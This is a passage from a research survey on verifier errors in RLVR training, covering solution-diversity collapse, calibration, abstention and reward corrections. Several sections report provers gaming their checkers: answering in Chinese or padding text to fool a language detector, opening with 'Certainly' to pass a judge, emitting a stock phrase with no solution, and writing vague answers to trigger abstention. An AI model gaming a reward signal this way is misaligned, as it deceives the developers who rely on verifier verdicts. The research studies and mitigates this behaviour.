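Egashira and colleagues conclude that such false rejections delay learning but have little effect on the final result. The model first unlearns the form that the verifier rejects, then learns the task from the remaining rewards. OLMo3-7B is a partial exception. It finished 9 points lower when it had to use the marker, though longer training might have closed the gap.

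In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classed as English. At first it rejected almost every answer. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both models' accuracy then improved, after a longer delay than with the formatting rules.

False acceptances caused the plateaus in these experiments, with accuracy no longer improving while still well below its usual level. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", Qwen learned to open with that word and reached a pass@1 of only 64.3%. Gupta and Joshi also attribute a plateau to false rejections that cover a whole domain. Egashira and colleagues argue this too, reasoning that a prover gets no useful signal from a domain where every answer fails, but they did not run the experiment.

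Other provers have adopted a form that their checker rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to add the LaTeX command for a boxed answer, which helped them pass a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. In another study they cover, a prover trained against a reward model for reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its responses, evidently because much of what it had learned was wording. With an LLM judge that stock openings easily fooled, 94% of a prover's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", with no solution.

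Ordinary checkers also favour some correct forms over others. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, and the checker had usually rejected those over language, formatting or notation. Training a prover on such verdicts would reward it for changing the form of its solutions. These studies show that provers change form, but none counts how many kinds of correct solution the prover wrote before and after training, which would be needed to measure how much variety was lost.

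### Narrowing under accurate verifiers

That loss is hard to measure because RLVR makes provers less varied even when the verifier is accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of problems with many correct solutions. In one group of tasks, the model has to colour a graph, and in another it has to reach a target number by arithmetic. A program checks each solution and identifies its kind, so rewording a solution doesn't count as variety. The researchers measure the chance that two correct solutions to the same problem are of different kinds, as in the third column of the worked example.

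Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on five types of task reduced this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for only 22.

Leading models also write few kinds of solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to colour 128 graphs eight times each. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. On the Python problems, which have several hundred valid solutions on average, about 500 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. These models were not tested before and after RLVR, so the results don't show that RLVR caused the narrowing.

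Solutions to ordinary mathematics problems become less varied too. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared correct solutions from a Qwen-2.5 model before and after GRPO. Variety fell on all six test sets by all three measures. The measures can give conflicting results for other methods. For example, R1-Zero-Div scored above 0.98 out of 1 on five test sets by one measure, but scored below the untrained model on five of the six by another.

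Many studies rely on pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a common pattern in which RLVR raises pass@1 while pass@k stagnates or falls below the original model's. Egashira and colleagues' results are mixed. Before training, Qwen reached a pass@16 of 93.8% when sampled with less randomness, compared with 91.0% after training with the accurate verifier. OLMo's rose from 81.0% to 96.2%.

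Pass@k is an indirect measure of variety. A prover that always writes the same correct solution has a perfect pass@k, as GPT-5.6 Sol nearly does on ModeBench. If the verifier checks only final answers, pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which may inflate the score of an untrained model that tries many different answers.

### Why the commonest solution tends to win

The simple model of the two styles predicts no narrowing if the verifier treats them equally. Rad and colleagues' analysis of plain GRPO does. If yᵢ is style i's share of the correct solutions, its growth is proportional to

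yᵢ(yᵢ − Σyⱼ²),

where the sum runs over all correct styles. With two styles at 60% and 40%, the sum is 0.52, so the first style grows and the second shrinks. The commonest style eventually takes over, even though the verifier accepts both equally often.

This happens because the prover learns only from solutions it samples. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain that a common style appears more often in each group of samples, so it gets more updates that raise its probability and becomes even more common. A style too rare to appear in a group gets no such updates. In their small simulation, GRPO settled on one correct output even when all correct outputs started with equal probability, and chance differences in the first samples determined which one.

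Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Lochab and colleagues say that the training objective doesn't favor one correct solution over another, and that sampling causes the loss. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the objective itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) links it to training for too long, both overall and on individual problems. None of these explanations depends on verifier errors.

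A strict verifier may favour a different style from the one that is already common. Suppose half of a prover's solutions are incorrect, and the verifier rejects all of them. Another 40% are correct and terse, with an acceptance rate of 75%, and 10% are correct and detailed, with an acceptance rate of 95%. The average reward is then 0.395. In Rad and colleagues' model, the push towards a style is its share times the difference between its reward and the average:

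- terse: 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.395) = 0.142;
- detailed: 0.10 × (0.95 − 0.395) = 0.056.

Terse solutions therefore become more common relative to detailed ones at first, although the verifier wrongly rejects them five times as often. This reverses once the prover makes almost no mistakes. The average reward then lies between 0.75 and 0.95, so a terse solution receives less than average and a detailed one receives more. Detailed solutions eventually overtake terse ones, unless they have become too rare for the prover to sample. A short training run could therefore be misleading about which solutions a strict verifier favours in the long run.

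### An experiment to separate the causes

No published experiment seems to have varied a verifier's strictness and measured the variety of correct solutions that its prover writes. None of the 16 training results that Gupta and Joshi tabulate reports this variety. ModeBench would be a good place to start, because its program already identifies the kind of each correct solution. A researcher could train copies of one prover with four verifiers:

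1. an accurate one;
2. one that rejects 15% of correct solutions at random, whatever their kind;
3. one that rejects 5% of some kinds and 25% of others, so that it also rejects 15% at the start;
4. one with the same overall rate as the third, but with the favoured and disfavoured kinds swapped.

The second verifier shows the effect of false rejections that don't depend on style, and comparing it with the third isolates the effect of treating styles differently. The fourth helps separate the verifier's bias from the prover's own. If the same kinds of solution dominate with both the third and fourth verifiers, the prover's initial tendencies matter more than the verifier's bias.

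The researcher should count the final solutions with the accurate program, because a strict verifier would leave out many solutions of the kinds it tends to reject. Each condition needs several runs, since chance can determine which kind of solution becomes most common. The researcher should compare provers both after equal training and at equal accuracy. False rejections slow learning, so after equal training, a prover trained with a strict verifier may give more varied solutions only because it has learned less. The training problems must also be the same in every condition, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that less varied training data makes a model's output less random.

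*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) suggests another measurement. In arithmetic puzzles, it separates cases where the prover never makes the first move of a solution from cases where it makes that move and then goes wrong. A strict verifier might make a prover less likely to start a certain kind of solution without affecting its ability to finish one.

A second stage should use a real verifier before and after hardening, because artificial errors may be easier or harder for a prover to avoid than natural ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered a training comparison to study natural false acceptances by test suites. The same approach could work for false rejections.

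### Rewarding variety

Several training methods try to preserve variety, but most of them operate on solutions the verifier has accepted. Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, shifts some of the learning signal from common correct solutions to rare ones. In their tests on three models and five sets of mathematics problems, it raised pass@64 by up to 10 points on one set and kept pass@1 competitive.

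d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store the first accepted example of each kind of solution, then train the prover on all the stored kinds equally often. On ModeBench, their method, Re:Max, gave a small Qwen model a pass@8 90% higher than an ordinary RLVR algorithm did, and an effective number of solution kinds 1.9 times as high. Other methods, including UCPO, did well on some types of task but not consistently.

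Re:Max might help with a verifier that rejects a quarter of terse solutions. The verifier has only a 0.4% chance of rejecting the first four, so one would soon enter the store. But if the verifier always rejects terse solutions, the store will never contain one. The store will also keep any wrong solution that the verifier accepts, and the prover will practise it as often as the correct ones. The published experiments don't test these cases because ModeBench's verifiers are accurate.

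*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the probability that the prover produces it. Each outcome's final share is then proportional to its reward. In the worked example, the detailed style would settle at 56% instead of approaching 100%. But if the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong solution 7% of the time, the prover will also keep writing 7 of these for every 95 detailed solutions.

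A prover's solutions can also become stereotyped without a verifier, if the prover is rewarded for closely matching a reference answer. *DARL* (2026) adds a reward for answers that differ from one another but remain consistent with the reference, to stop the model from overfitting to the exact wording. Tests tied to one reference patch create a similar problem.

### When a standard form helps

Less variety can be harmless or even useful. D'Aliberti and colleagues point out that more kinds of solution aren't inherently better, and that a solution that passes the verifier may still be risky or costly to use. A standard form can also make solutions easier to check. A checker that compares strings might reject "1/2" when it expects "0.5", but this won't happen if every prover writes "0.5". In Anil and colleagues' image task, a fixed way of giving coordinates made a reliable protocol possible.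 Kirchner and colleagues' prover changed its style during training, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions.

A standard form is easier to justify for presentation than for method. A prover loses little by always putting its answer in a box. But suppose it can use two methods, each of which solves 60% of problems, with independent failures. By trying both, it solves 84%. If training removes one method, it solves 60%, however many attempts it makes.

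Variety also protects a prover when conditions change. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability equally across correct solutions gives the best worst-case result when some of them may stop working and nobody knows which. A prover that uses one solution 95% of the time and another 5% could fall to 5% accuracy if the first stopped working, while one that uses both equally would keep 50% if either did. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested a similar case by removing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, from each task. Provers trained with their method were more likely to have another valid answer among the eight they had already given.

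The form a checker rewards may also be useless to the person who needs the solution. Qwen's Chinese answers satisfied the rule against English but would not help someone who reads only English. A developer who wants a standard form should therefore choose it deliberately and check that correct solutions by different methods can still pass. Kim and Lee's decoupled game is one way to do this, because training the translator to use a standard form need not narrow the solver's methods, though the solver's own RLVR training could still narrow them.

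## Can calibration or abstention win back the rejected solutions?

If a hardened verifier rejects too many correct solutions, its developer can try to recover them without retraining it. One option is to convert its scores into accurate probabilities and choose a threshold based on how harmful it is to accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. This takes little work but adds no new information about any solution. Another option is to let the verifier abstain when its confidence is low and pass the solution to a second check, which adds information but also makes errors.

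### Correcting a score for the mix of solutions

A verifier is calibrated if 40% of the solutions it scores at 0.4 are correct, 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and so on. This depends on the mix of solutions. Suppose half of the solutions in a verifier's training data were wrong, but a developer uses it on a prover that is right 90% of the time. A score of 0.4 now understates the chance that a solution is correct. The developer can correct the score using odds:

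1. A probability of 0.4 means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.
2. Before the verifier reads a solution, the odds that it is correct were 1 in the training data and are 0.9/0.1 = 9 in use.
3. The corrected odds are 2/3 × 9 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or 0.86.

A verifier that rejects solutions scoring below 0.5 would have rejected this one, although it is probably correct. Correcting every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.1. If the prover were right only 10% of the time, the same calculation would lower a score of 0.4 to 0.07.

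The calculation assumes that only the mix of correct and wrong solutions has changed, and that each kind is as likely to score 0.4 as it was in the training data. If the prover's errors are subtler than those in the training data, and ten times as likely to score 0.4, the odds that a solution with that score is correct fall from 6 to 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.38. The 90% figure is also an average. The prover may be right far less often on the hardest problems, and a correction based on the average would make the verifier too lenient there.

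Even when the assumption holds, the correction can let in many wrong solutions. In the earlier worked example, the original verifier's best threshold for an even mix of correct and wrong solutions was 1.5, which accepts 69% of correct solutions and 31% of subtle errors. When 90% of solutions are correct, accepting every solution that is more likely to be correct than wrong means lowering the threshold to −0.7, which accepts 99.7% of correct solutions and 96% of subtle errors. This reduces the share of solutions the verifier misjudges from 31% to 10%, the same share it would misjudge if it accepted everything.

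### Choosing thresholds from costs

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if both errors are equally bad. Let p be the calibrated probability that a solution is correct, A the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the solution costs (1 − p)A on average, and rejecting it costs pR. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + R).

If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold for acceptance is 10/11, or about 0.91. The solution with a corrected probability of 0.86 falls below this threshold, so it is deliberately rejected even though it is probably correct.

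Now let the verifier abstain at a cost of 0.3, which has to cover the second check and the mistakes that check makes. Abstaining is cheaper than accepting when 10(1 − p) is more than 0.3, and cheaper than rejecting when p is more than 0.3. The verifier should therefore:

- accept if p is above 0.97;
- reject if p is below 0.3;
- abstain in between.

This is Chow's rule. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) trace research on classifiers that can abstain to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. With these error penalties, abstaining is not worthwhile if its own penalty exceeds 0.91, because either accepting or rejecting will then always have an expected penalty that is no higher.

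The table applies these costs to the original and retrained verifiers from the worked example, assuming that half of all solutions are correct and every error is subtle.

| Verifier | Can it abstain? | Correct solutions: accepted / abstained / rejected | Subtle errors: accepted / abstained / rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 4% / – / 96% | 0.3% / – / 99.7% | 0.49 |
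| Original | Yes | 0.1% / 91% / 9% | Almost none / 64% / 36% | 0.28 |
| Retrained | No | 77% / – / 23% | 1.2% / – / 98.8% | 0.17 |
| Retrained | Yes | 63% / 33% / 4% | 0.4% / 11% / 89% | 0.10 |

Abstention cuts the retrained verifier's false rejections from 23% to 4%. It also withdraws some acceptances, because the confidence required to accept a solution rises from 91% to 97%. A third of correct solutions go to the second check, which determines how many of them the developer gets back. The original verifier is so poor at spotting subtle errors that it sends nearly every correct solution to the second check. Its average penalty is 0.28, hardly better than the 0.30 from sending everything straight there.

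### What calibration leaves unchanged

Calibration changes the scores but not their order. The correction for a 90% success rate turns scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 into 0.69, 0.86 and 0.95. If a wrong solution scored 0.7 and a correct one 0.4, any threshold that accepts the correct solution still accepts the wrong one. The verifier could already reach every pair of error rates with some threshold before calibration that it can reach afterward, so the ROC curve stays the same.

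A developer can do better by calibrating separately for each subject or level of difficulty. This can change the ranking of solutions to different problems because it uses information missing from the original score. It still can't reorder two solutions to the same problem.

Calibration can reveal a badly placed threshold, however. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. They used a threshold to convert the model's continuous score into a verdict. If the scores follow the normal model used earlier, a lower threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers would accept 85% of correct ones instead of 61%. Youden's J would rise from 0.59 to 0.75 with no retraining. Real scores may not follow the normal model, though, and El Mansouri and colleagues made their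 wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones, which may be easier to spot than a prover's own mistakes.

Even a verdict without a score can be converted into a probability that the answer is correct. With AceMath-7B-RM's error rates, a rejected answer has a 29% chance of being correct if half of all answers are correct, but a 78% chance if 90% are. Under the costs above, a developer should let the rejection stand in the first case and check the answer again in the second.

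These probabilities stop being accurate when the prover changes. A prover in training makes more of the errors that score well, so a score that once meant 97% may come to mean much less. The prover may also get better at the task, which would make a threshold set for its earlier output too strict. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak prover's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. They add that nobody has directly measured such a shift in verdicts during reinforcement learning. A developer who relies on calibration would have to keep labelling solutions from the current prover.

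### Reviewing only the rejections

Rule-based checkers for mathematics are good candidates for a second check because they rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. In the audit mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (*TinyV*, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and counted a rejected answer as correct only if two LLMs agreed that it was. A manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake.

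The checker probably rejected somewhat more than 10% of correct answers. The model wrote about a million answers in all, and the rate would be about 10% if every answer outside the audit was correct and accepted. But some of those answers must have been wrong or in a format that the checker couldn't read, which would make the rate higher. The paper's abstract says that over 38% of model-generated responses "suffer from false negatives", but that figure is not the false-rejection rate.

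False rejections also leave a prover with fewer groups to learn from. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every answer in 50% of the groups of eight, while LLM annotators rejected every answer in only 35%. The prover therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the prover's answer as input and predicts whether the two answers match. Its training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, some real rejections and others synthetic variants. In the audit, 38.5% of rejected answers were correct, so the odds correction would lower a TinyV probability of 0.5 to 0.385. Using TinyV made training 6% slower.

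Xu and colleagues trained two provers on 5,000 problems chosen because the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected answers to them. The last row for each prover below is the average of its scores on the MATH, AMC and Olympiad test sets.

| Prover | Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three other sets | 49.5% | 49.7% |
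| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Three other sets | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled for their hard-to-check answers. An LLM graded that set, but a rule-based checker graded the others. Those sets may understate the benefit, because the checker would again have rejected correct answers in unusual forms.

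### When a second check makes the verdicts worse

A check that reviews only rejections can turn them into acceptances but can never remove an acceptance, so it adds false acceptances as well as correct ones. Suppose the rule-based checker rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.86. The second verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones. Together they accept 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and J rises to 0.92.

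With a less careful reviewer, which accepts 15% of the wrong answers, J falls to 0.82. J also falls if the rule-based checker rejects few correct answers to begin with. If it rejects only 2% of them, its J is 0.98, and even the careful reviewer lowers J to 0.95. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has reported TinyV's own false-acceptance rate, so it is unclear how often its reviews help.

Cai and colleagues got worse results using TinyV to review rejections. Compared with training on the rule-based checker alone, average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.5 to 1.8 points for three of their four provers and rose by 0.4 points for the other. The choice of training problems may explain the difference. Cai and colleagues used DeepScaleR, which Xu and colleagues describe as a collection of problems with easily checked answers. A rule-based checker should make few false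 rejections there, so a second check would have few correct answers to recover and many wrong ones that it could accept by mistake. Cai and colleagues also sent only about a tenth of rejections for review by default, so identical answers could receive different rewards.

Reviewing rejections also gives a prover another way to get a wrong answer accepted. The second verifier may accept an answer that the rule-based checker would always have rejected, so the prover needs to fool only whichever verifier is easier to fool. TinyV limits this risk because it compares a short answer with a reference and doesn't read an argument that could mislead it. A second verifier for proofs would lack this protection because it would have to read the argument.

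Gupta and Joshi's survey also suggests that more accurate verdicts often bring modest gains in training. Another system, which uses a model to recheck answers that rules reject, improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but training took 25.7% longer. Replacing the rule-based checker Math-Verify with xVerify, a far more accurate judge, added only 0.8 points.

### Correcting the training signal

A developer can also keep the verdicts and change how training uses them. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each reward with

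(reward − F) / J,

where F is the false-acceptance rate. If F is 10% and the verifier rejects 20% of correct solutions, J is 0.7. An accepted solution then earns 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct solution earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0, just as with a perfect verifier.

This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because normalising the rewards within each group cancels any shift or rescaling. If the verifier accepts two solutions out of eight, each accepted solution gets a normalised reward of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58, with or without the correction.

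El Mansouri and colleagues therefore tested the correction mainly in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean still cancels F, so the correction only multiplies reward differences by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. This restores the strength of the learning signal, which random errors reduce to J times its original size, but it doesn't identify which rejected solutions were correct.

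With AceMath-7B-RM as the verifier, the correction raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 70.9% to 73.2% for Qwen3-0.6B. Other results suggest that correcting for errors doesn't fully explain these gains. When the researchers added random errors to accurate verdicts at the rates in the example above, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it, but only 65.7% when trained on the accurate verdicts. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Larger updates alone might also have helped. Training with accurate verdicts and rewards multiplied by 1.43 would test this.

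For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under accurate verdicts. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy then rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with AceMath-7B-RM. They also tried correcting the rewards alone, which according to their algebra should leave every update unchanged, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. The drop looks more like chance variation between runs than evidence that both adjustments are necessary, which is how they interpret it. If it is chance variation, chance could also produce gains of two or three points.

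Cai and colleagues' forward correction requires only the false-rejection rate. If that rate is 20%, an accepted solution gets a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one a weight of −0.8. Correct solutions then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions, those average −0.7, so training discourages wrong solutions and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages correct ones. The method applies these weights directly in the update, without GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel them.

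Cai and colleagues estimate the false-rejection rate during training by sending a random tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV. Suppose the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 724. TinyV reviews about 72 of the rejected answers and classifies 6 as correct, which suggests about 60 false rejections in all and a rate of 60/360, or 17%. If TinyV also accepted 5% of the wrong answers it reviewed, the estimate would rise to about 24%.

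The table gives average accuracy on the six test sets.

| Prover | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Checker with TinyV reviews | TinyV reviews and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
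| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the rule-based checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. TinyV therefore seems more useful for estimating an error rate than for overturning individual verdicts. But the correction also puts much more weight on rejected solutions than ordinary GRPO does, and the comparison doesn't show how much that extra weight would help if the verifier were accurate.

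In another test, Cai and colleagues set the false-rejection rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and held the false-acceptance rate at 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6% after training without a correction, which was below its starting point, and 31.9% after training with the forward correction.

A correction based on an average rate still doesn't remove the verifier's bias toward some correct solutions. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 95% of detailed solutions and 75% of terse ones, the false-rejection rate starts at 15%, so the forward correction gives accepted solutions a weight of 0.15 and rejected ones a weight of −0.85. The average weight is then +0.10 for detailed solutions and −0.10 for terse ones. The gap is still 0.20, so the prover still learns to avoid terse solutions.

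Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer failure. The forward correction didn't help, even using the true error rates, when the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. They also found no test of either correction against false acceptances that a prover can learn to trigger.

### Can abstention stop an attacker?

A verifier might try to abstain whenever a solution looks deceptive. Suppose it did this reliably, while also rejecting ordinary errors and seldom abstaining on correct solutions. A developer could then count every abstention as a rejection and have a robust verifier with a high acceptance rate. So detecting deceptive solutions can't be easier than building such a verifier.

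The argument takes more work for images, because knowing that an image has been altered doesn't tell a classifier what the image shows. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, starts with a classifier that labels ordinary images correctly and either abstains or gives the right label after any alteration of size up to ε. To classify an image altered by up to ε/2, he searches all images within ε/2 of it for one on which the classifier doesn't abstain. The original is among them, so the search always succeeds. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the classifier's label for it must be right. The search is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reliable detector can in principle be turned into a robust classifier.

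Goldwasser and colleagues allow an attacker to submit any example, and prove that abstention can still provide a guarantee if the classifier sees a whole batch of unlabelled examples before it decides. The guarantee needs the batch because an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it. A verifier that judges each solution separately by a fixed rule will keep accepting a wrong solution that it has accepted once, whereas in a batch the repeated solutions stand out.

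Their method, Rejectron, works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with it on nearly all the labelled examples but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

The guarantee limits the sum of the error rate on the attacker's examples and the abstention rate on examples like those in the training data. With n examples, the limit is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d measures how flexible the type of classifier is. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this scaling in general. Neural networks are so flexible that the formula would give no useful limit for an LLM verifier. In the paper's experiments on handwritten letters, a simple version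 of a related method abstained mostly on repeated mistakes and on capital letters absent from the training data.

The guarantee also does little to protect correct solutions written in a new style. The abstention rate on new examples can exceed the rate on familiar ones by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the prover adopts a form absent from the training data, the verifier may abstain on every solution, correct or not.

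Reinforcement learning supplies the batch that this approach needs, since the prover writes many solutions before each update. But a sudden cluster of similar solutions may be either an exploit or a correct method that the prover has just learned. Labelling a few solutions from the cluster would usually show which it is, and takes much less work than labelling the whole batch.

Another approach gives a guarantee for ordinary solutions only. In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi have an LLM judge defer to a stronger one when its confidence is below a threshold set using human-labelled examples. A developer who labels 99 randomly chosen solutions above the threshold and finds no errors can be 95% sure that at least 97% of the solutions above it are correct. If only 96% were correct, the chance of finding no errors in 99 would be less than 2%. The guarantee applies to solutions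 from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds once a prover starts training against the judge.

### What a prover learns from an abstention

If a developer trains a prover with a verifier that can abstain, each abstention needs a reward, and its value affects whether the prover learns to produce or avoid solutions on which the verifier abstains. Suppose the verifier accepts two solutions in a group of eight, rejects four and abstains on two, one of which is correct. The table shows how far each solution's reward is above or below the group mean.

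| Reward for an abstention | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | +0.68 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.63 | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| None (dropped from the group) | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |

If an abstention receives no reward, it affects the prover's training the same way a rejection does. A correct solution that the verifier was unsure about gets the same penalty as a wrong one, so abstention doesn't recover it for training.

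Giving abstained solutions a partial reward is riskier. Training makes an abstained solution more likely whenever its reward exceeds the share of judged solutions that the verifier accepts, which is a third in this group. On a harder problem, the verifier might reject all six solutions it judges, so with a reward of 0.3 for abstentions, only the two abstained solutions would earn anything. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier can't judge, for instance by being vague, and it learns this fastest on the problems it can't solve. Setting the reward to the share of abstained solutions that are correct wouldn't fix this, because that share falls as the prover submits more vague wrong solutions.

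Dropping abstained solutions avoids both effects within a group. It is equivalent to giving them the average reward of the judged solutions, so training pushes the prover neither towards nor away from them. This removes the penalty on correct solutions, but also on wrong ones.

However, if a developer drops every solution of a hard-to-judge kind, the prover gets no practice at producing that kind. Xu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can lower performance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on DeepScaleR's easily checked problems, compared with 58.6% after training on problems whose answers the same rule-based checker often misjudged. The two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty and subject, so leaving out hard-to-check answers may not explain the whole gap.

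The remaining option is to reward each solution the verifier abstains on according to a second check. The correct one earns 1 and the wrong one 0, if the second check is right. If checking every abstention is impractical, the developer can review a random tenth of them, give those solutions ten times the usual weight in training and leave the others out. The prover then gets about the same signal on average as from a full review, though with more noise, and it gains nothing by being vague unless it can also fool the second check. None of the training experiments described here has compared these ways of rewarding an abstention.
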